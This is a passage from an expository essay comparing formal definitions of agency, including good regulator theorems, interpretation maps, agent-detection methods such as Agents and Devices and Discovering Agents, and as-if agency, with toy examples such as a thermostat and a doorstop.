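Ignoring the input would normally be a mistake. Someone who sees 3:59 and knows how clocks work will conclude that 4:00 comes next, whereas the minutes move to "00", which stands for every full hour. To make this update correct, Baltieri and colleagues use a blurred model kernel κ, which replaces the true next state with the set of all states that f doesn't distinguish from it. According to κ, 3:59 can lead to any full hour, so the input carries no information about what comes next.

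The beliefs also never overlap, because f sends each original state to only one state of the model. This rules out much of ordinary learning, such as when a detective who suspects two people clears one and so moves to a smaller belief inside the first. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that interpretation maps are a more general notion of a model than that of the internal model principle, which covers only this restricted kind of reasoner.

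### Beliefs from regulation alone

Virgo and colleagues presented their own "good regulator theorem" at the Artificial Life conference in October 2025. Researchers in that field have built many simple agents that perform tasks with no apparent model, so a theorem about all regulators has to account for them. The new theorem doesn't require the controller to run by itself or to observe the whole plant (the system being controlled), and it treats the plant and the environment as one system.

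The agent is a deterministic Moore machine with output ω(m) and next state g(m, s). The environment has a state h. When it receives an action a, it moves to a new state h′ and produces an input s for the agent, which we write as e(h, a) = (h′, s). The observer then chooses two sets of pairs (m, h):

- The *good set* G contains the pairs that count as success. It can concern the environment, as when a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 °C and 25 °C, or the agent itself, as when an animal has to maintain its body temperature.
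- The *regulating set* R is a non-empty part of G that agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

The agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists. It must be able to stay successful from at least one starting point, but it need not reach success from any other.

Virgo and colleagues derive the agent's beliefs from R and its goals from G, taking one agent state at a time. The *belief map* is ψ(m) = {h : (m, h) ∈ R}, the set of environment states consistent with R when the agent is in state m. The *normative map* is φ(m) = {h : (m, h) ∈ G}, the set of environment states that satisfy the agent's goal in state m.

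Suppose that someone knows that the environment is in some set of states B, takes action a and receives input s. The states that remain possible are

update(B, a, s) = {h′ : e(h, a) = (h′, s) for some h in B}.

The belief map is consistent if

update(ψ(m), ω(m), s) ⊆ ψ(g(m, s))

for every m and s. The new belief must contain every state that remains possible, but it may contain others too. The agent may therefore forget things, which the probabilistic consistency equation doesn't allow.

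According to Lemma 3.2, agent and environment never leave R exactly when ψ is consistent, with the real environment as the agent's model. Suppose (m, h) is any pair in R, and let e(h, ω(m)) = (h′, s). Never leaving R means that the next pair, (g(m, s), h′), is also in R. By the definition of ψ, this means that h′ is in ψ(g(m, s)) whenever h is in ψ(m). For a given m and s, the states h′ that can arise in this way form the set update(ψ(m), ω(m), s). This set must therefore lie within ψ(g(m, s)), which is the consistency condition. Each step also works in reverse.

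R is non-empty exactly when ψ(m) is non-empty for at least one m, and R lies within G exactly when ψ(m) ⊆ φ(m) for every m. These two facts complete the proof of Theorem 3.4, which states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it consistent beliefs about the environment according to which its goal is always satisfied. The two descriptions contain the same information, since ψ and φ are R and G in another form.

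### Two switches and a thermostat

The smallest interesting case is the pursuit on a track with two squares. The environment flips between 0 and 1 at every step, and so does the agent, which receives no information. The goal is for their states to match. From (0,0) they move to (1,1) and back, so {(0,0), (1,1)} is a regulating set. It gives ψ(0) = {0} and ψ(1) = {1}, so we read agent state 0 as believing that the environment is in state 0, and agent state 1 as believing that it is in state 1. When both are in state 0, the environment flips to 1 and the agent moves to state 1, so its new belief is correct.

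With a different goal, the same states stand for different beliefs:

| Goal | Largest regulating set | Belief in state 0 | Belief in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | (0,0), (1,1) | "0" | "1" |
| Differ | (0,1), (1,0) | "1" | "0" |
| None (every pair is good) | all four pairs | "0 or 1" | "0 or 1" |

If the goal is for the two to match but they start out mismatched, they never match. The attributed belief is then false at every step, although it always updates correctly.

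A better agent would sense a mismatch and wait for one step, as the pursuer does. But under the goal of matching, it gets the same beliefs as the agent that flips blindly, because a mismatch never occurs inside the regulating set. A mismatch is a subjectively impossible input, and the consistency condition doesn't restrict what the agent does after one. The theorem therefore doesn't capture the better agent's ability to recover from errors. Harwood similarly objects that the internal model principle covers only the good states, although an agent that steers towards them from bad states would need to model the bad states too.

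Errors do matter when the goal allows some of them. Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. A thermostat senses the new temperature, switches the heating on at 19 °C or below and off at 21 °C or above, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the goal is to keep the room between 19 °C and 21 °C, the largest regulating set pairs "on" with 19 and 20, and "off" with 20 and 21. We can therefore read "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21 °C.

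Neither Conant and Ashby's theorem nor the internal model principle covers this thermostat. It senses only the outcome, it has to keep reacting while the room is at a good temperature, and its two beliefs overlap. It also discards information. If the heating is on at 19 °C, the next reading is 20 °C, which determines the temperature exactly. But the heating stays on, and that state still represents the belief that the temperature is 19 or 20 °C.

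### The doorstop

The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which achieves its goal of holding a door open but has only one state. With a single agent state, the regulating set is a set of environment states that the environment never leaves, and the doorstop "believes" at every step that the environment is somewhere in that set. The belief is consistent because it remains true. Since the belief never changes, this interpretation is trivial, and Virgo and colleagues advise against taking it too seriously.

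Virgo and colleagues answer the examples of regulation without a model in the same way: such agents do have models under the theorem, but the models may be trivial. At the other extreme, they place a detective who gathers clues and eliminates suspects, and whose attributed beliefs would reflect real knowledge of the case. Many simple robots and animals fall in between. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must start by building a model, because the designer of a doorstop doesn't need one.

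This makes the slogan true, but no longer useful for most of what people have used it for. If even a doorstop has a model, then we learn nothing about what is inside a brain from the fact that it regulates something. The observer also supplies the model's dynamics. The model that the theorem attributes to the thermostat includes information about how fast the room warms, although the thermostat's two states contain none. Thobani would take this as a reason for a stricter definition, on which a model must make predictions that represent variables in the world and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. Virgo and colleagues instead accept the broad definition and treat triviality as a matter of degree, although they do not yet have a measure of it.

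The theorem still has some content, because the goal can sometimes rule out a trivial reading. Since ψ(m) must lie within φ(m), two agent states can't share a non-empty belief if the goal allows them no environment states in common. This is why the agent that flips between 0 and 1 must have different beliefs in its two states when the goal is to match. But if the goal concerns only the environment, φ(m) is the same for every m and the argument doesn't apply. The thermostat's beliefs differ because of the dynamics, which require the heating to be off at 21 °C and on at 19 °C.

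Wentworth gets a more substantial model by requiring more of the regulator. In his version, the regulator receives some data, stores a summary, and only later learns which of many tasks it has to perform. If any two different posteriors about the system call for different actions in at least one task, and the summary contains no more than optimal performance needs, then the summary must be equivalent to the Bayesian posterior. A doorstop does not meet these requirements because it cannot store a summary of the data. The result applies only to regulators that are optimal at a wide range of tasks and store nothing unnecessary, so it has little bearing on a thermostat.

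Virgo and colleagues prove their theorem only for deterministic systems in discrete time. They expect it to extend easily to systems with several possible next states, but not to systems with probabilities. One difficulty is that the agent and environment must never leave a regulating set. If at every step the room had a one-in-a-billion chance of losing five degrees, the thermostat would have no regulating set, even if it kept the room comfortable for years.

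## Could this account be used to detect agents?

So far the observer has had both a system and an interpretation, and has only had to check whether they fit. Detecting agents would also require finding the interpretation. Biehl and Virgo outline an algorithm that would take in a Moore machine, specified by its states, inputs, outputs, dynamics μ and output rule ω. It would then search for a set of hidden states, a model kernel κ, a reward function r and an interpretation map ψ that together satisfy Definition 5.

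To check even one candidate interpretation, the algorithm has to solve a POMDP and compare the optimal action with the machine's output in every state. The search also has no definite end, because an interpretation can have any number of hidden states, and one with eleven might work even if none with ten does.

For many machines, though, we already know whether an interpretation exists. Every deterministic machine with finitely many inputs has one, in which it holds beliefs about a copy of itself. A discrete machine in which noise makes every transition possible has one only if its output never changes. A detector that only reported whether an interpretation exists would therefore be of little use. A good one would have to return interpretations that help someone understand the system. The formalism makes one part of this easier, because ψ can assign the same belief to many states, so nobody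 has to specify beforehand which details of the internal state matter.

### Drawing the boundary

Biehl and Virgo assume that someone has already separated the system from its surroundings. They consider Moore machines general enough to represent the digital computers that control most artificial agents, and the wiring of those computers shows what is an input and what is an output. But a universe as a whole has no inputs or outputs. They note that we may need to define an individual or a boundary before we can ask which parts of a universe are agents, and they point to earlier work on this in cellular automata and stochastic differential equations.

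The Game of Life shows the difficulty. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, depending on their neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that travels diagonally across the grid. The cells that make up the glider change as it moves, so an observer who wants to treat it as a machine must first decide which cells belong to it at each moment and which surrounding cells are its inputs.

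Trying every possible boundary would be slow, since even 30 cells have more than a billion subsets. It also wouldn't help to detect agents, because every fixed, finite region would qualify, including those that stay empty. A region's next state depends only on its current state and on the cells just outside it, so the region is a deterministic machine with finitely many inputs, and any such machine is an agent under some interpretation.

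### Choosing among interpretations

Even with a fixed boundary, many interpretations fit, and the account gives no way to rank them. Biehl, Virgo and their co-authors have suggested studying all the interpretations together, scoring them, or giving priority to those in which the system maintains itself.

Studying the possible readings together doesn't give a single answer, but the set can still be informative because it reflects what information a machine keeps. For example, a machine that stores separate totals of +1 and −1 allows more readings than the two-coin counter, which stores only the difference.

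A score could measure how much an interpretation simplifies the description of a system. An interpretation that gives the push-button lamp beliefs about a second lamp would score badly, because its model kernel and reward just repeat the description of the lamp. Interpreting a chess program as wanting to win would score much better. Defining simplicity without deciding the result in advance is difficult.

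Self-maintenance is a natural criterion for organisms, and the 2025 theorem on regulators already allows goals of this kind. But it would not help with a thermostat or a chess program, which seem to have other goals, and it could wrongly count a boulder as an agent because a boulder lasts a long time without doing anything.

Virgo and colleagues also mention the possibility that evolution selected for one particular interpretation. In that case the detector would need the system's history as well as its dynamics.

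### What other tests must observe

Other researchers have started from different evidence. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examines how the behaviour would change if actions had different effects. Work on the free energy principle derives beliefs from how a system and its environment behave together, and McGregor's later work considers the system's whole pattern of responses.

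| Approach | What the observer must know | What makes the system an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Biehl and Virgo | Internal states and their dynamics | Its states and outputs fit a solution to some POMDP |
| Orseau and colleagues | A record of inputs and outputs | A goal explains the record better than a reactive rule does |
| Kenton and colleagues | Results of experiments on the system and its surroundings | It would change its policy if its actions had different effects |
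| Free energy principle | Joint dynamics of system and environment | Its internal states encode beliefs about the real environment |
| McGregor and colleagues | Responses to every possible sequence of inputs | Its behaviour is the best for some goal and environment |

Orseau and colleagues describe a *device* by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* by a goal, from which its outputs follow by planning. They give the two descriptions equal prior probability and apply Bayes' rule:

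P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [P(record | agent) + P(record | device)].

Each likelihood is an average over many possible devices or goals. Agents may also make mistakes, and because the observer doesn't know how often, the observer averages over possible error rates too.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device could react only to its last move and whatever was in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was about four in a billion. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the odds were about 100,000 to 1 in favour of an agent. Definition 5 would not allow the same reading, because the triangle made mistakes on the way.

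The result depends on which agents and devices the observer includes. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It counted as an agent if agents could change their goals, and as a device if they couldn't. The result also depends on how the observer scores simplicity. If the observer weights devices only by program length, any agent can be rewritten as a device by including a planner, which lengthens the program by a fixed amount. If the observer also penalises devices for computing time, but doesn't penalise agents for planning time, then "everything may look like an agent". Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They show that ranking is possible, but that it depends heavily on such choices. In the grid experiments they assume that the agent knows the map, so they infer its goals but not its beliefs, although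 their general framework allows agents with imperfect models.

Kenton and colleagues object that a record of behaviour can't separate an agent from a lucky accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is optimal for blocking the flow, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would behave differently if it knew that its actions had different effects. Their main example is a mouse on ice, which moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right finds it 70% of the time and choosing left 30%. If the experimenter reverses the cheese's odds and the mouse can learn this, the mouse starts choosing left.

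To separate goals from means, they also cut causal links. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it found cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to how slippery the ice was. The mouse therefore cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) similarly, counting the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy. Under Definition 5, which ignores how a system came about, the thermostat qualifies on its own.

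The two accounts also treat adaptation differently. Kenton and colleagues treat a change in the effects of actions as an experiment on the world, whereas in Definition 5 the observer chooses the assumed effects of actions as part of κ. A mouse that learns where the cheese usually is can fit Definition 5 only if the hidden state includes the cheese's usual position, so that the mouse's adaptation counts as ordinary belief updating.

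Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the right agents and goals, but only under strong assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every intervention. The observer must also choose the variables, and leaving one out can change which of the others count as decisions or goals. If a human and a robot share a goal, the method merges them into one agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the method depends on a distinction between ordinary variables and "mechanism" variables, which Kenton and colleagues leave undefined. The same causal model can contain an agent or not, depending on whether someone has written the mechanisms as separate variables.

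The free energy principle avoids some of these choices by tying beliefs to the real environment. McGregor and colleagues note that work in this tradition tends to look for a single privileged assignment of beliefs. The principle also allows approximate inference, which Definition 5 doesn't. But it assumes that the system and its environment are stationary, meaning that their overall statistics don't change over time, which is a strong assumption for an animal that grows and dies. Virgo and colleagues think this assumption is used to derive a model from the environment, and that it might be unnecessary if the model and the environment were kept separate. Biehl and Virgo report that a later paper, in a setting closer to the original principle, also lets the model differ from the environment.

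### Judging behaviour alone

McGregor's research programme of *as-if agency* studies mathematically what it takes to treat a system as if it were an agent. It leaves open whether a "true" agent would have to meet further conditions. McGregor and colleagues quote the basic definition from his paper *The Bayesian Stance* (2017). A system is an as-if agent, relative to a theory of rationality and a set of cognitive parameters, if its effects on its environment are roughly the decisions that the theory recommends for those parameters, with room for mistakes.

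The 2021 paper on beliefs belongs to the same programme but interprets internal states. The two papers on formalising the intentional stance return to behaviour. Their central object is a *transducer*. It consists of a probability distribution over the next output and a rule that gives a new transducer for each possible pair of input and output. This definition refers to itself, but the mathematical technique of coinduction makes it rigorous. A transducer describes how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, but not what is inside the system.

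A *policy* π is a transducer that receives sensor values s and produces actions a. A *teleo-environment* E receives actions and produces sensor values, along with a signal of success or no success that the system never sees. The system's goal is to succeed at least once. If π maximizes the chance of this in E, the observer may attribute to the system the beliefs and goal that E represents.

McGregor and colleagues write the chance of success as S(π, E), which satisfies

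S(π, E) = P(success now) + Σₐ,ₛ P(a, s, no success now) S(π′, E′).

Here π′ is what the policy becomes after a and s, and E′ is what the environment becomes after a, s and no success. Later steps affect the total only in the cases where success hasn't happened, which is why the attributed beliefs update as if the system had not yet succeeded. The equation also leads to their main theorem on updating. If π′ were not the best policy for E′, replacing it with a better one would raise S(π, E), so π would not have been optimal. An optimal policy therefore remains optimal for the updated environment, and the observer can keep attributing the updated beliefs.

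Their result is that only deterministic behaviours can be uniquely optimal. A random behaviour is a mixture of other behaviours, and its chance of success is the average of theirs, so one of them must do at least as well. McGregor and colleagues see the result as a challenge to the method in *Agents and Devices*. That method still gives definite answers because it compares limited classes of agents and devices, but the answers then depend heavily on the choice of classes.

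Requiring unique optimality would exclude some empty interpretations. The environment would have to give every sensor value a positive probability at every step, as long as the system behaves optimally. Otherwise the system could respond to an impossible value in any way without reducing its chance of success. This would rule out interpreting the faulty lamp as certain that nobody will ever press its button.

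When McGregor and colleagues compare a policy only with others that have the same limits, they allow for what a system can't do but not for mistakes, since the policy must still be the best in its class. The attributed beliefs may also fail to update properly, even if the system, unlike the absent-minded driver, remembers something. For example, a system might have two memory states and receive signal 1 or 2 at each step. To keep succeeding, it must first answer 3 and then always repeat the last signal. That takes three memory states, so the best two-state system repeats only signal 1 and answers 3 to signal 2, which gives it one last chance. Another two-state system repeats both signals but has a 1% chance of answering 3 where it should answer 2. It will probably fail at the first step, but if it doesn't, it is almost certain to succeed. So the system that was best at the start is no longer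 the best after the first step.

Leaving out internal states has some advantages. A purely behavioural test with the same rewards would let us attribute the right beliefs about consumers to Hansen's three-state controller, whereas Definition 5 does not. Internal noise would also be a problem only if it affected behaviour.

But the observer can no longer say where the beliefs are. The original two-coin counter has no outputs, so it has no behaviour to interpret, whereas the 2021 paper's method allows beliefs to be read from its states. The observer must also make the same attributions to two systems that behave identically, even if one calculates its answers and the other looks them up. A teleo-environment also combines belief and goal in one object, whereas Definition 5 has separate terms for them, κ and r.

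Neither approach captures how a belief is represented. McGregor and colleagues point out that someone can believe a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Their framework can't express the difference, because both beliefs describe the same state of the world. Definition 5 can't express it either, because it defines a belief as a probability distribution over hidden states.

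### Relevance to agent foundations

*Agent foundations* is the study of what agents are when they are part of the world they act in. Biehl and Virgo's account helps with one of its basic difficulties by showing that whether a description fits a system can have a definite answer even though an observer chose the description. It also keeps the agent's model separate from the world, so an agent can be wrong about the world it is part of. The self-copying construction is a warning to anyone defining agency that agents will turn up almost everywhere if the observer may choose any model and any goal.

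Researchers in agent foundations have made little use of this work. Kenton and colleagues list seven earlier ways of characterising agents, several from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, but do not include the 2021 paper's. Wentworth and Harwood, whose work on regulators is closer to this account, started from older theorems in control theory. However, two organisations interested in AI alignment, PIBBSS and the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague, supported McGregor and colleagues' work.

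One reason may be that the account doesn't yet do what people in this field would want from a detector. Kenton and colleagues want tools for discovering goal-directed systems because AI systems that pursue goals competently may be dangerous, especially in conditions their designers didn't anticipate. A definition suited to that purpose should let an observer find an agent without knowing in advance where it is, apply despite noise and mistakes, and help predict what the system will do in new situations. Definition 5 applies only when the boundary is already given and the system is exactly optimal. It also assumes that the observer knows the full dynamics, and someone who knows those can already work out how the system will respond to any input.

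Alex Flint's 2020 definition of an *optimising system* is any part of the universe that reliably ends up in one of a few target states. This starts closer to physics, because an observer can look for such a system without first separating an agent from its environment. But Kenton and colleagues object that it leaves open which part of the system is the agent.

The boundary is usually less of a problem with trained AI systems, because their inputs and outputs are known. The 2025 paper on regulators links this case to work on extracting world models from agents by Jonathan Richens, who also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, and others (2025). A researcher who extracts a model from a system wants to know what that model contains, but the regulator theorem guarantees only that some model exists, and it may be as trivial as the doorstop's.
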